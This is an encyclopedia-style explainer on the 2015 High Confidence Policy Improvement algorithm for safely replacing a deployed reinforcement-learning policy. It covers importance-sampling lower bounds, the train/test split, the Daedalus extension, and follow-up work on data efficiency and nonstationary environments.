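# High Confidence Policy Improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015)

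## The problem and the guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the outcomes of earlier decisions how to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee that the decision rule they produce will work. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed an algorithm for organisations that already have a working rule and records of how it performed. The algorithm searches those records for a better rule and returns either one new rule or none. The user decides in advance how much risk of getting a worse rule to accept.

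Philip Thomas was then finishing a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and also worked with Adobe Research. Georgios Theocharous was at Adobe Research, and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh held posts there and at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research. Adobe sells a product called Adobe Target, which chooses the advertisements and offers shown to each visitor to a client's website, and the company wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could choose them better.

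### The advertisement case

When someone opens a page with space for an advertisement, the software has a list of facts about that person, called the *state*: location, hour of the day, number of earlier visits and offers already shown. The *action* is the advertisement the software shows, and the *reward* is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might show a certain kind of visitor a loan offer with probability 0.7 and a savings offer with probability 0.3. A companion paper, *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh), defines a *trajectory* as the sequence of states, actions and rewards over all of one person's visits.

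The *return* of a trajectory τ is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here T is the maximum number of steps in a trajectory, and R_min and R_max are lower and upper bounds on the sum. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and at most 20 visits, the return for a person who clicks three times is 3/20, or 0.15. The *performance* of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, which is the average return over infinitely many visitors.

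Nobody can observe a policy's performance directly, and in advertising even a rough estimate takes a lot of data. An earlier paper on evaluation, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and a proposed replacement about 0.086. That 12% gain would be worth having, but it amounts to roughly one extra click per hundred visitors, and most trajectories contain no clicks.

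### Why a working policy is hard to replace

A hospital is in a similar position with more at stake. Doctors who treat a disease already follow a policy in the sense above, and an algorithm could use their records to find a better one. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which grew out of this work, uses the treatment of a sometimes fatal disease as its motivating example. If the algorithm is wrong, patients could be harmed before anyone discovers the mistake.

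Checking a new policy by trying it on some of the visitors or patients exposes them to the harm it might cause. A simulator avoids this, but Theocharous and colleagues describe accurate simulators of advertising systems as notoriously hard to learn. A third option is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the new policy's performance from data that other policies generated. Its estimates vary so much from one data set to the next that an estimate with no statement of confidence gives a manager little reason to act. The evaluation paper lists applications that such worries were holding back, including news recommendation, patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses and the automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol.

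Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a retrospective on the work at Adobe, that one should never deploy a policy that does worse than its predecessor. No finite set of records can guarantee this, but the 2015 algorithm lets the user limit how often a worse policy is deployed.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The user supplies two numbers. The *baseline*, ρ−, is the lowest performance that the user will accept, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of falling below it. The guarantee is then:

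Pr(the algorithm returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ−) ≤ δ

In all their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and ρ− to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. They call δ the "confidence level", but statisticians usually use that term for 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 means 95% confidence. If the algorithm cannot find a policy that passes its test, it returns No Solution Found, and the current policy stays in place.

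The probability in this statement comes from the randomness in which trajectories were recorded. The baseline, δ and each candidate policy's true performance are fixed. If many companies in identical circumstances each ran the algorithm on their own records, the expected fraction that received a policy whose true performance is below the baseline would be at most δ.

The guarantee is that the algorithm returns a bad policy with probability at most δ. This does not mean that a returned policy is good with probability 1 − δ, and Thomas gives a counterexample. Suppose an algorithm ignores the data, outputs No Solution Found with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns some policy. It returns a bad policy at most 5% of the time, so it meets the guarantee for δ = 0.05. But if the user sets the baseline above the performance of the best possible policy, every policy it returns is bad. An algorithm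 that always outputs No Solution Found also meets the guarantee, but it is useless. The guarantee alone is therefore easy to meet. The achievement, if there is one, is to meet it while often returning good policies from a realistic amount of data, which has to be tested by experiment.

The paper uses "safe" in different senses for policies and algorithms. A policy is safe if the available data allow the user to conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that its performance reaches the baseline. Thomas and colleagues stress that this describes what the user can believe given the data, not the policy itself. Thomas calls a policy "good" if ρ(π) ≥ ρ− and "bad" otherwise, whatever anyone knows about it. In the advertising simulator, the replacement policy was better than the existing one, at 0.086 clicks against 0.0765, but it took about 2 million trajectories for the 95% lower bound on its performance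 to rise just above the existing policy, to 0.077. With much less data, the same good policy would not have counted as safe. A bad policy can also count as safe if the data happen to make it look better than it is, and δ limits how often this occurs.

### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *safe* only if its guarantee holds however the user tunes it and requires only that the environment be a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the decision-maker may see only part of the state. The probabilities governing how the state changes and what the decision-maker sees stay the same from one trajectory to the next.

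That last condition, *stationarity*, often fails in practice. Thomas gives the examples of a robot whose joints have worn since the data were collected, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug, so that an algorithm using the old records would be too optimistic about the drug. Even the exact guarantee therefore holds exactly only if the model's assumptions are true, and for a real website or hospital it is an approximation of unknown quality. Any method that learns from past data needs some assumption of this kind.

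A *semi-safe* algorithm would be safe if one further assumption, which is false but reasonable, were true. Typically, it assumes that the average of many noisy estimates follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true when there are enough estimates. Of the paper's three statistical bounds, a concentration inequality makes the algorithm safe, while a t-test and a bootstrap make it semi-safe but need less data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* defends this compromise on the grounds that, in a changing environment, the false assumption about the average may be minor compared with the false assumption that the environment is stationary. This is a fair point about the relative size of the two errors, but they can add up.

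### Other meanings of safety

Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "safe" usually describes methods that change either what the learner maximises, to account for risk, or how it explores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts the field into these two groups. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues instead maximises ordinary expected return and controls when a new policy may replace the current one.

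One common meaning of safety is avoiding dangerous states. *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe regions and calls a policy safe if, wherever some available action is unsafe, the policy's most favoured action is safe. Safety in this sense is a property of the policy, and someone with a full description of the environment could check it state by state without statistics. The 2015 algorithm has no list of forbidden states, so a policy that passes through terrible states can still exceed the algorithm's baseline if it makes up the loss elsewhere.

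Safety can also mean avoiding harm while a learner is still learning by trial and error. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) addresses this by confining the data-gathering policy to a set of safe states, with a small allowance for leaving it. The basic form of Thomas and colleagues' method avoids the issue because it learns from records of policies that people had already chosen to run.

The restriction to expected return matters more than the difference in vocabulary, because an average can rise while the worst outcomes get much worse. García and Fernández reproduce a small example, due to Matthias Heger, with two policies whose expected returns, before any rescaling, are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The policy with the slightly higher average can end with a return as low as 44 + 2γ, while the other never falls below 310 + 2γ. Suppose that the steady policy is in use and its performance is the baseline.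 Given enough data on both actions, a safe algorithm could replace it with the erratic one. This would correctly count as an improvement, since the return would rise by one point on average, even though it would occasionally fall by 266. In a hospital, this could mean a treatment that helps most patients a little and kills a few. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to measure harm separately and require its expected total to stay below a threshold. This helps when the designer can name the harm in advance, but it still limits only an average.

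The guarantee also does not protect against a reward that measures the wrong thing. Theocharous and colleagues compare two hypothetical policies for advertising a car. The first offers a discount immediately, and visitors either take it or leave for good, which earns 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor. The second leads people through several visits before offering the discount, and earns 6 clicks from 4 visitors over 17 visits. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers clicks per visit from 0.5 to 0.35 but triples clicks per visitor from 0.5 to 1.5. A high-confidence guarantee could favor either policy, depending on which measure the user chose, and neither measure reflects whether buyers were happy with their purchase. Thomas acknowledges the problem and cites Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine gives its makers what they ask for, not what they should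 have asked for. He says he knows of no specific solution other than adjusting the reward by trial and error.

### Conservative policy iteration

The idea of guaranteed improvement dates back at least to 2002, when Kakade and Langford introduced *conservative policy iteration* in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Thomas and colleagues write that this algorithm and its derivatives were the only earlier ones they knew of that improve the policy at every change.

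Kakade and Langford started from a weakness of the standard greedy method, which estimates the value of every action and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), which for γ = 0.99 is 198 times ε. Their algorithm moves only part of the way. Given the current policy π and a greedy proposal π′, it forms the mixture

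π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

The step size α depends on the *policy advantage* A, which measures how much better the actions of π′ are than those of π, averaged over the states that π visits. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α = (1−γ)A/4R raises performance by at least A²/8R. The algorithm estimates A from fresh trajectories, stops if the estimate is too small, and otherwise mixes π′ into π and repeats. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves performance.

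Kakade and Langford's algorithm is limited in practice because it needs a *restart distribution*, a distribution of states, chosen by the designer, from which it can start trajectories. A website can't control who arrives in this way. The algorithm also guarantees improvement only as measured from those chosen starting states, and Kakade and Langford concede that, in general, it is impossible for every update to improve performance from the real starting states as well.

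Conservative policy iteration also needs a lot of data. The paper that introduced it gives the number of trajectories in big-O notation, which describes how a quantity grows and leaves out constant factors, but the constants can be recovered from its appendix. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality there requires about 720,000 trajectories to check one proposed change. This is consistent with the experiments by Thomas and colleagues, in which conservative policy iteration needed more trajectories to make a single change than their plots cover. The plot for their own test problem, a four-by-four grid that an agent must cross, runs to about 1,400 trajectories.

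In his dissertation, Thomas rightly calls this comparison unfair to the older algorithm. Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to show how the need for data grows with the size of a problem, and did not expect users to run the algorithm with those numbers. They also proved a stronger guarantee, that if the current policy is far enough from the best one, conservative policy iteration will, with high probability, change and improve it using an amount of data fixed in advance. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues may output No Solution Found indefinitely, however poor the current policy is. In the dissertation, Thomas replaced the name "high confidence policy improvement" with "safe policy improvement" because the old name wrongly implied that an improvement was assured.

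Giving up that promise lets the algorithm work with the records a company already has, provided that it can draw a trustworthy lower bound on a policy's performance from them. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh had worked out such a bound in their evaluation paper, presented at the AAAI conference the same year. The method in that paper takes a policy from any source and computes a lower bound on its performance that holds with a given confidence. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* adds a search for a policy worth testing and a test of that policy on data held out from the search. Thomas's dissertation of September 2015 joins the two papers and refines their estimators. By then, Thomas reports, researchers at Adobe were using the confidence bounds to assess new policies and were working to pass the technique on to the team behind Adobe Target.

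## Bounding a new policy's performance from old data

Before the algorithm recommends a new policy, it must compute a lower bound on that policy's performance, using only trajectories that other policies generated. All three of the paper's bounds use *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded return by how likely the new policy would have been to take the recorded actions, relative to the policy that generated them.

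### Importance sampling

Write π_e for the new policy and π_b for the behaviour policy that generated a trajectory τ. The *importance-weighted return* of τ is

X = R(τ) × ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

The product, taken over every step of the trajectory, is the importance weight.

A single value of X tells us little, but X is *unbiased*, which means that its expected value is exactly the new policy's performance. The reason is that a trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for each state and reward. The environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio, so the weight equals Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b). Averaging over the trajectories that π_b generates then gives

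Σ Pr(τ|π_b) × R(τ) × Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) × R(τ) = ρ(π_e)

Nobody has to know or estimate how the environment behaves.

Suppose every trajectory has two steps, and the return is 1 if the policy takes action A both times and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy chooses A with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.8. A trajectory with two As has weight (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56, and every other trajectory contributes 0. A quarter of the recorded trajectories have two As, so the mean of X is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This equals the new policy's expected return, since it takes A twice with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

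Importance sampling can't measure the results of actions that the behaviour policy never takes. If the new policy takes such actions, the estimate leaves out the returns that would follow them. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, this omission can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound computed from it remains valid. Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix to their evaluation paper.

The problem is worse for long trajectories. Over 20 steps, the largest weight in the example is 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000. Suppose the return is 1 only if all 20 actions are A. The new policy would achieve this in about 1.2% of trajectories, but the behaviour policy does so about once in a million. A company with 100,000 trajectories would have only a 9% chance of having recorded at least one such trajectory, so it would usually estimate the new policy's performance as 0. If it had recorded one, its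 estimate would be 0.12, about ten times too high. These errors average out over many data sets, but the company has only one. A distribution like this, where nearly all the values are small and a few are enormous, has a *heavy upper tail*.

### A bound that caps the largest values

A *concentration inequality* limits how far the average of some independent samples is likely to be from the true mean, whatever the number of samples. The usual inequalities include a penalty proportional to the largest value that a sample could possibly take, which makes them useless when that value is in the billions. In the evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues avoided the penalty by replacing each X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a cap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

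ρ(π_e) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of trajectories, and Ȳ and s² are the mean and sample variance of the capped values. If c is the largest possible value of X, the cap changes nothing and the bound is Maurer and Pontil's 2009 empirical Bernstein inequality.

Capping never raises the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. In the two-step example, a cap of 2 would lower the mean from 0.64 to 0.5. Capping would not work for an upper bound. A low cap discards some of the return, while a high cap enlarges the middle term of the formula, so the best cap is somewhere in between.

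The inequality holds only if the user fixes the cap c without looking at the data that go into the bound. Someone who tried many caps on the same trajectories and kept the highest bound would too often get one that was too high. The algorithm therefore uses 1/20 of the trajectories to predict which cap will give the highest bound, and computes the bound from the other 19/20. Thomas and colleagues admit that this procedure is ad hoc, but with it the user does not have to work out the largest possible weight. A more general form of the inequality works with data from several behaviour policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes later bounds that smooth the weights logarithmically instead of capping them, and that hold for choosing a policy as well as for evaluating one.

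### The t-test and the bootstrap

The capped bound is the safe one. The simpler of the two semi-safe bounds comes from Student's t-test:

lower bound = X̄ − t × s / √n

Here X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the uncapped values, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution (about 1.66 for 80 trajectories and δ = 0.05). The bound would be exact if X̄ were normally distributed, but if the values have a heavy tail, n may have to be very large before X̄ is close to normal. The error usually makes the bound too cautious, because most data sets contain too few of the rare, huge values and so have too low a mean. When a huge value does appear, it increases s as well as X̄.

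The other approximate method is the *bootstrap*, which uses the data themselves to estimate how much X̄ varies. The algorithm draws n values at random from the n recorded ones, with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. A simple bootstrap with δ = 0.05 would sort the 2,000 means and report roughly the hundredth smallest. Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa, for "bias-corrected and accelerated", which reports the mean at position 2,001 × Φ(z_L) instead, where

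z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The correction z₀ depends on the fraction of resampled means that fall below X̄. The acceleration a measures how lopsided the data are, and the algorithm computes it by leaving out one trajectory at a time and recomputing the mean. If z₀ and a are both 0, the formula gives the hundredth mean again. Medical researchers commonly use BCa, but its error rate isn't guaranteed to stay below δ with a finite sample.

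The two-step example shows how much the choice of bound matters. The baseline is the behaviour policy's performance, 0.5² = 0.25, with δ = 0.05 and c = 2.56. To remove the effect of chance, these calculations assume that the sample mean and variance equal their true values, 0.64 and 1.23. With 80 trajectories, the t-test gives a lower bound of about 0.43 and BCa about 0.42, so the new policy passes easily. The capped bound subtracts 0.28 for the range and 0.34 for the variance, which leaves about 0.02, so the policy fails. With 200 trajectories, the capped bound rises to about 0.32 and the policy passes. (These counts leave out the trajectories set aside for choosing c.) The new policy would first pass the t-test at 24 trajectories, but it would need 153, about six times as many, to pass the capped bound with its exact guarantee, even though it is more than twice as good as the old policy.

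### How the bounds performed

In the evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues compared their inequality with three older ones on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The average importance-weighted return was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were:

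| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped (the new inequality) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless because they are negative, and performance can't be. The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein inequalities depend on the largest possible value of X, which was over a billion, even though the largest observed value was about 316. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest observed value instead, but it requires all the data to come from a single behaviour policy. The best cap on X was around 100, which reduced the penalty for range to less than 0.01.

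The same paper's test on the advertising simulator was harder because clicks are rare. With the first 2 million trajectories, the method could only just certify an improvement, and Thomas and colleagues remark that so small a guaranteed gain may not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million raised the bound from 0.077 to 0.0803, still below the new policy's true value of 0.086. They then ran the new policy in the simulator for a million trajectories, and the bound reached about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a typo). The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could feasibly collect this much data, but a hospital could not realistically do so.

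A 95% lower bound should also exceed the true mean no more than 5% of the time. To check this, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, whose mean is 100, and counted how often each bound came out above 100. They used between 20 and 2,000 samples and ran 100,000 trials. The capped bound never exceeded the mean, which shows how conservative it is. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with few samples and approached 5% with many, while BCa's stayed around 5% throughout.

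Thomas and colleagues chose this distribution because its upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but it does so only loosely. About one draw in 23 million exceeds ten times the mean, whereas the largest of 100,000 values in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The test is good evidence that BCa works on moderately skewed data, but it provides little evidence about long trajectories with extreme weights.

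### What the bounds assume

All three bounds need the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each recorded action. Software can log these probabilities, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each treatment. Estimating the probabilities from the records introduces errors that multiply along the trajectory. If the analyst in the two-step example believed that the behaviour policy chose A with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5, the estimate would centre on 0.79 instead of 0.64. Over 20 steps, the weight of a trajectory made up entirely of As would be about eight times too large.

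In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affected their own confidence intervals, which also use importance weights. In a simulated inventory problem, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 1/11, or about 0.09. The intervals remained reliable with errors of 0.005 in these probabilities, but with errors of 0.01 or more they contained the true performance less often than they should have.

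The trajectories must also be independent. If one person visits a website on two devices and is recorded as two people, the data contain less information than the same number of independent trajectories would, and the bound will be too high. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) gives bounds that require neither independent data nor known action probabilities, but they do not use importance sampling and rest on other assumptions.

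Rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 also matters for safety. Most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls the estimate towards zero. If returns are negative, this makes the estimate optimistic. Rescaling makes zero the worst possible return, so the pull makes the estimate pessimistic instead. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that, in preliminary experiments, bootstrap bounds were overconfident when returns had not been rescaled.

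### Getting by with less data

Few organisations have millions of trajectories. Thomas himself conceded the point within a year: Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that exact bounds often need an impractical amount of data before they are tight enough to be useful. One remedy is to learn a model of the environment from the records and let it do part of the work. A *doubly robust* estimator, which Jiang and Li had recently extended to reinforcement learning, starts from the model's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct it. For one trajectory, the estimate is

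v̂(s₁) + Σₜ γ^(t−1) wₜ [rₜ + γv̂(sₜ₊₁) − q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here v̂(s) is the return the model predicts from state s under the new policy, q̂(s, a) is the prediction if the first action is a, and wₜ is the importance weight of the first t actions. The expression in brackets is the model's error at step t. In the two-step example, a correct model predicts 0.64 at the start and makes no errors afterwards, so every trajectory gives 0.64 and the variance falls from 1.23 to 0. If the model is bad, the estimate may vary a great deal, but it remains unbiased as long as the action probabilities are known. Even a perfect model can't remove all the variance when the environment is random.

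Thomas and Brunskill reduced the variance further by dividing the weights at each step by their sum over all trajectories. This weighted estimator is slightly biased. With a single trajectory it estimates the behaviour policy's performance, and it shifts towards the new policy's as data accumulate. On a four-by-four grid, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of any other method they tried. The model alone did better where it was accurate, so they also built MAGIC, which combines the model with the weighted estimator, using importance weights for early steps and the model for later ones.

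*Bootstrapping with Models* computed lower bounds by resampling whole trajectories and recomputing either a purely model-based estimate or the weighted doubly robust one. On mountain car and on a task of steering past cliffs, both methods generally got close to the true performance with less data than bootstraps that used importance sampling alone. When the model was of the wrong kind, though, the purely model-based bound settled on the wrong value however much data it had. In the cliff experiment that value was too low, which risks only rejecting a good policy, but such a bound could also be too high. The bias in the doubly robust version is less worrying when deciding whether to replace the current policy, because it pulls the estimate towards the current policy's performance. If the new policy is worse, its estimate should still fall below that performance. The paper recommends the exact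 bounds wherever safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data exist.

More recent results suggest a limit to how much models can help. Mandyam and colleagues generated artificial trajectories to supplement real ones. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, simply pooling the two gave a 95% interval that was only 0.008 wide and missed the true value. Their corrected method gave an interval 1.19 wide that contained it, compared with 1.48 for a bootstrap with importance sampling. On real hospital records of potassium treatment, where the generative model was poor, the corrected interval around the true value of 0.746 was also 1.19 wide, too wide to help anyone choose a treatment. The plain bootstrap interval was slightly narrower, at 1.09.

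### When the environment changes

More data do not help if conditions have changed since they were collected. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of records from the website of an Adobe customer. Orders per visit differed significantly between the first 500 days and the next 500 (p < 0.005), so a bound that treated all the records alike would have described an average of past conditions. The paper proposed computing an importance-sampling estimate for each period and extrapolating the series with a standard forecasting method. This cut the typical prediction error from 68 to 17 on a mountain car task in which the car's acceleration gradually deteriorated. It halved the error on the marketing data set that changed most and made no difference on the one that changed least.

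Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, turned forecasting into a safety test. Their algorithm forecasts the future performance of both policies and switches only if the new policy's lower bound exceeds the current policy's upper bound. They compared it with a test that assumes a stationary environment, allowing each to be wrong 5% of the time. In a simulated shop whose customers' interests followed a seasonal cycle, the results were:

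| Speed of change | Stationary test: worse policy | Forecasting test: worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The stationary test did worst when change was slow, because it kept approving policies on estimates that were going out of date. When change is fast, returns vary so much that the test seldom approves anything. The experiment supports the 2015 paper's view that wrongly assuming stationarity can do more harm than using an approximate bound. It also shows that the error rate can reach 20% under a 5% limit, with no sign of this in the data. When nothing changed, however, the stationary test achieved a larger improvement than the forecasting method, 0.85 against 0.62.

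Methods for changing environments replace stationarity with weaker assumptions. The forecasting test assumes that performance changes smoothly and for reasons unrelated to the policy's own actions. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, let a policy's actions alter its environment, but assume that the way the environment changes stays fixed. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) allows sudden jumps in the rewards if the user knows when they occurred. For one-step decisions, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use recurring patterns. For example, to predict how a music recommender will do next Saturday, their estimator can give weight to records from earlier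 weekends and use a fitted model of the rewards to adjust for other changes.

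## Finding, testing and deploying a new policy

A 95% lower bound is reliable for one policy chosen in advance, but the algorithm has to choose among many. Suppose it used all the data to test two policies and returned either one that passed. If both are bad, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent tests, it can be as high as 64%. Statisticians call this the *multiple-comparisons problem*.

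In his dissertation, Thomas describes the obvious approach of using all the data to pick the policy with the highest lower bound on performance, then returning that policy if the bound reaches the baseline. This produced far too many errors in preliminary experiments. He compares it to forming a hypothesis from an experiment and then citing the same experiment as confirmation.

### One candidate, one test

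A common correction is to test each of k policies at the stricter level δ/k, but every test then needs more data. A researcher who wants to know which of several symptoms a drug relieves has to accept this cost. A company looking for a better policy needs only one, so Thomas and colleagues test only one:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
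3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance, using only the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches ρ−. Otherwise, output No Solution Found.

The test data are not used to choose the candidate, so the bound is as reliable as it would be for a policy fixed in advance, and a bad candidate passes with probability at most δ. This holds however the search works, although a poor search can make the algorithm useless. The guarantee requires a single test, because trying other candidates on the same test set after getting No Solution Found reintroduces the problem of multiple comparisons.

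### What the search looks for

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but most of them look for the highest expected return, and the policy they find may be one whose performance the data can't pin down. Thomas and colleagues' search takes the coming test into account. It gives each policy π the score

f(π) = g(π) if the predicted lower bound is at least ρ−, and the predicted lower bound otherwise

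Here g(π) is an estimate of the policy's performance, the sum of the importance-weighted returns divided by the sum of the importance weights. It varies less than the ordinary average but is biased. The bias can cause the search to choose a worse policy, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

The predicted lower bound estimates the bound that the safety test will produce. The algorithm computes it from the mean and spread of the training data, but uses the size of the test set in the formula. In the two-step example from the previous section, the new policy's importance-weighted returns have mean 0.64 and variance 1.23, and the baseline is 0.25. Of 100 trajectories, 20 are used for the search and 80 for the safety test. If the sample mean and variance equal their true values, the t-test bound for 20 trajectories is 0.21, which is below the baseline. The predicted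 bound for 80 trajectories is 0.43, so the search correctly treats the policy as likely to pass.

Suppose one policy has a predicted performance of 0.7 and a predicted bound of 0.2, while another has 0.5 and 0.3. With a baseline of 0.25, the first policy scores 0.2 because its predicted bound is below the baseline, and the second scores its predicted performance of 0.5. The search therefore prefers the second policy, which has lower predicted performance but will probably pass. If no policy is predicted to pass, the search chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

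Thomas and colleagues represent each policy as a list of numerical parameters and use an optimiser called CMA-ES to search for the parameters with the highest score. CMA-ES tries a batch of random settings, draws the next batch closer to the ones that scored best, and repeats.

### The guard against overfitting

A search over a small training set tends to find policies that fit chance outcomes in the data. If a few trajectories happened to earn high returns, a policy that makes their actions more probable will look excellent on the training set but fail on the test data. This *overfitting* causes the algorithm to miss improvements, but it doesn't make deployment less safe, because the algorithm only deploys policies that pass the test.

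The remedy is to keep the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. The search considers only mixtures of the form

μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s)

where π can be any policy and α lies between 0 and 1. Conservative policy iteration uses the same kind of mixture. If α = 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the new probability can't fall below 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 or rise above 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

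Mixing also makes the candidate easier to evaluate. If the initial policy generated the data, the importance weight for that action is at most 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 per step, compared with 2.5 without mixing. Over ten such steps, mixing reduces the largest possible weight from about 9,500 to about 270.

A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out the best policies. The algorithm chooses α by *cross-validation*. It divides the training set into k parts, where k is the smaller of 20 and half the number of training trajectories. For each α, it leaves out each part in turn, searches for the best mixture using the other parts, and scores the result on the part left out. It then takes the α with the highest average score and searches again using the whole training set. This is slow because each α can require 20 searches and, with the bootstrap, each policy that a search considers requires 2,000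 resamplings.

Thomas reports that candidates often failed the test after the search predicted they would pass. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) attribute this to relying on one candidate chosen from a fifth of the data. They studied a simpler problem, in which a policy treats everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. One of their methods tests a single cutoff, and the other tests several and corrects for multiple comparisons. At a 5% error level, both methods produced policies that passed more than twice as often as those from an adapted t-test version of the 2015 algorithm on two synthetic problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French trial of job-search counselling. The adapted exact version found no improvements, although at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the baseline. Since the single-cutoff method also did well, much of the gain must come from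 a less variable estimator rather than from testing more candidates.

Later work has not settled whether to split the data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the split, and its method erred in at most 5% of over 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. *SNPL* (2025) learns and tests on the whole data set, relying on *algorithmic stability*, which roughly means that changing one record hardly affects which policy the algorithm chooses.

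### Daedalus

The algorithm described so far makes only one decision. Thomas and colleagues also give a repeated version, called Daedalus, which keeps a list of accepted policies that at first contains only the initial policy. In each round, Daedalus deploys the policy on the list with the highest predicted performance and records a fixed number, β, of new trajectories. It adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then runs the search and the safety test. If the candidate passes and has higher predicted performance than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

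In the experiments, the baseline stayed the same as the policies improved. Suppose a company starts at 0.08 clicks per visitor and Daedalus raises this to 0.12. The guarantee still covers only a fall below 0.08, and a prediction is the only safeguard against the next policy being worse than the current one. A user who wants more protection can raise the baseline after each improvement, but this makes the test harder to pass.

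The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so Daedalus accepts a bad policy with probability at most δ in any one round, but the risk accumulates over rounds. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}, which for δ = 0.05 would be 10% however long Daedalus ran. A reader, Dohyun P. Kim, pointed out the mistake. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to min{1, kδ}, which his dissertation had already given.

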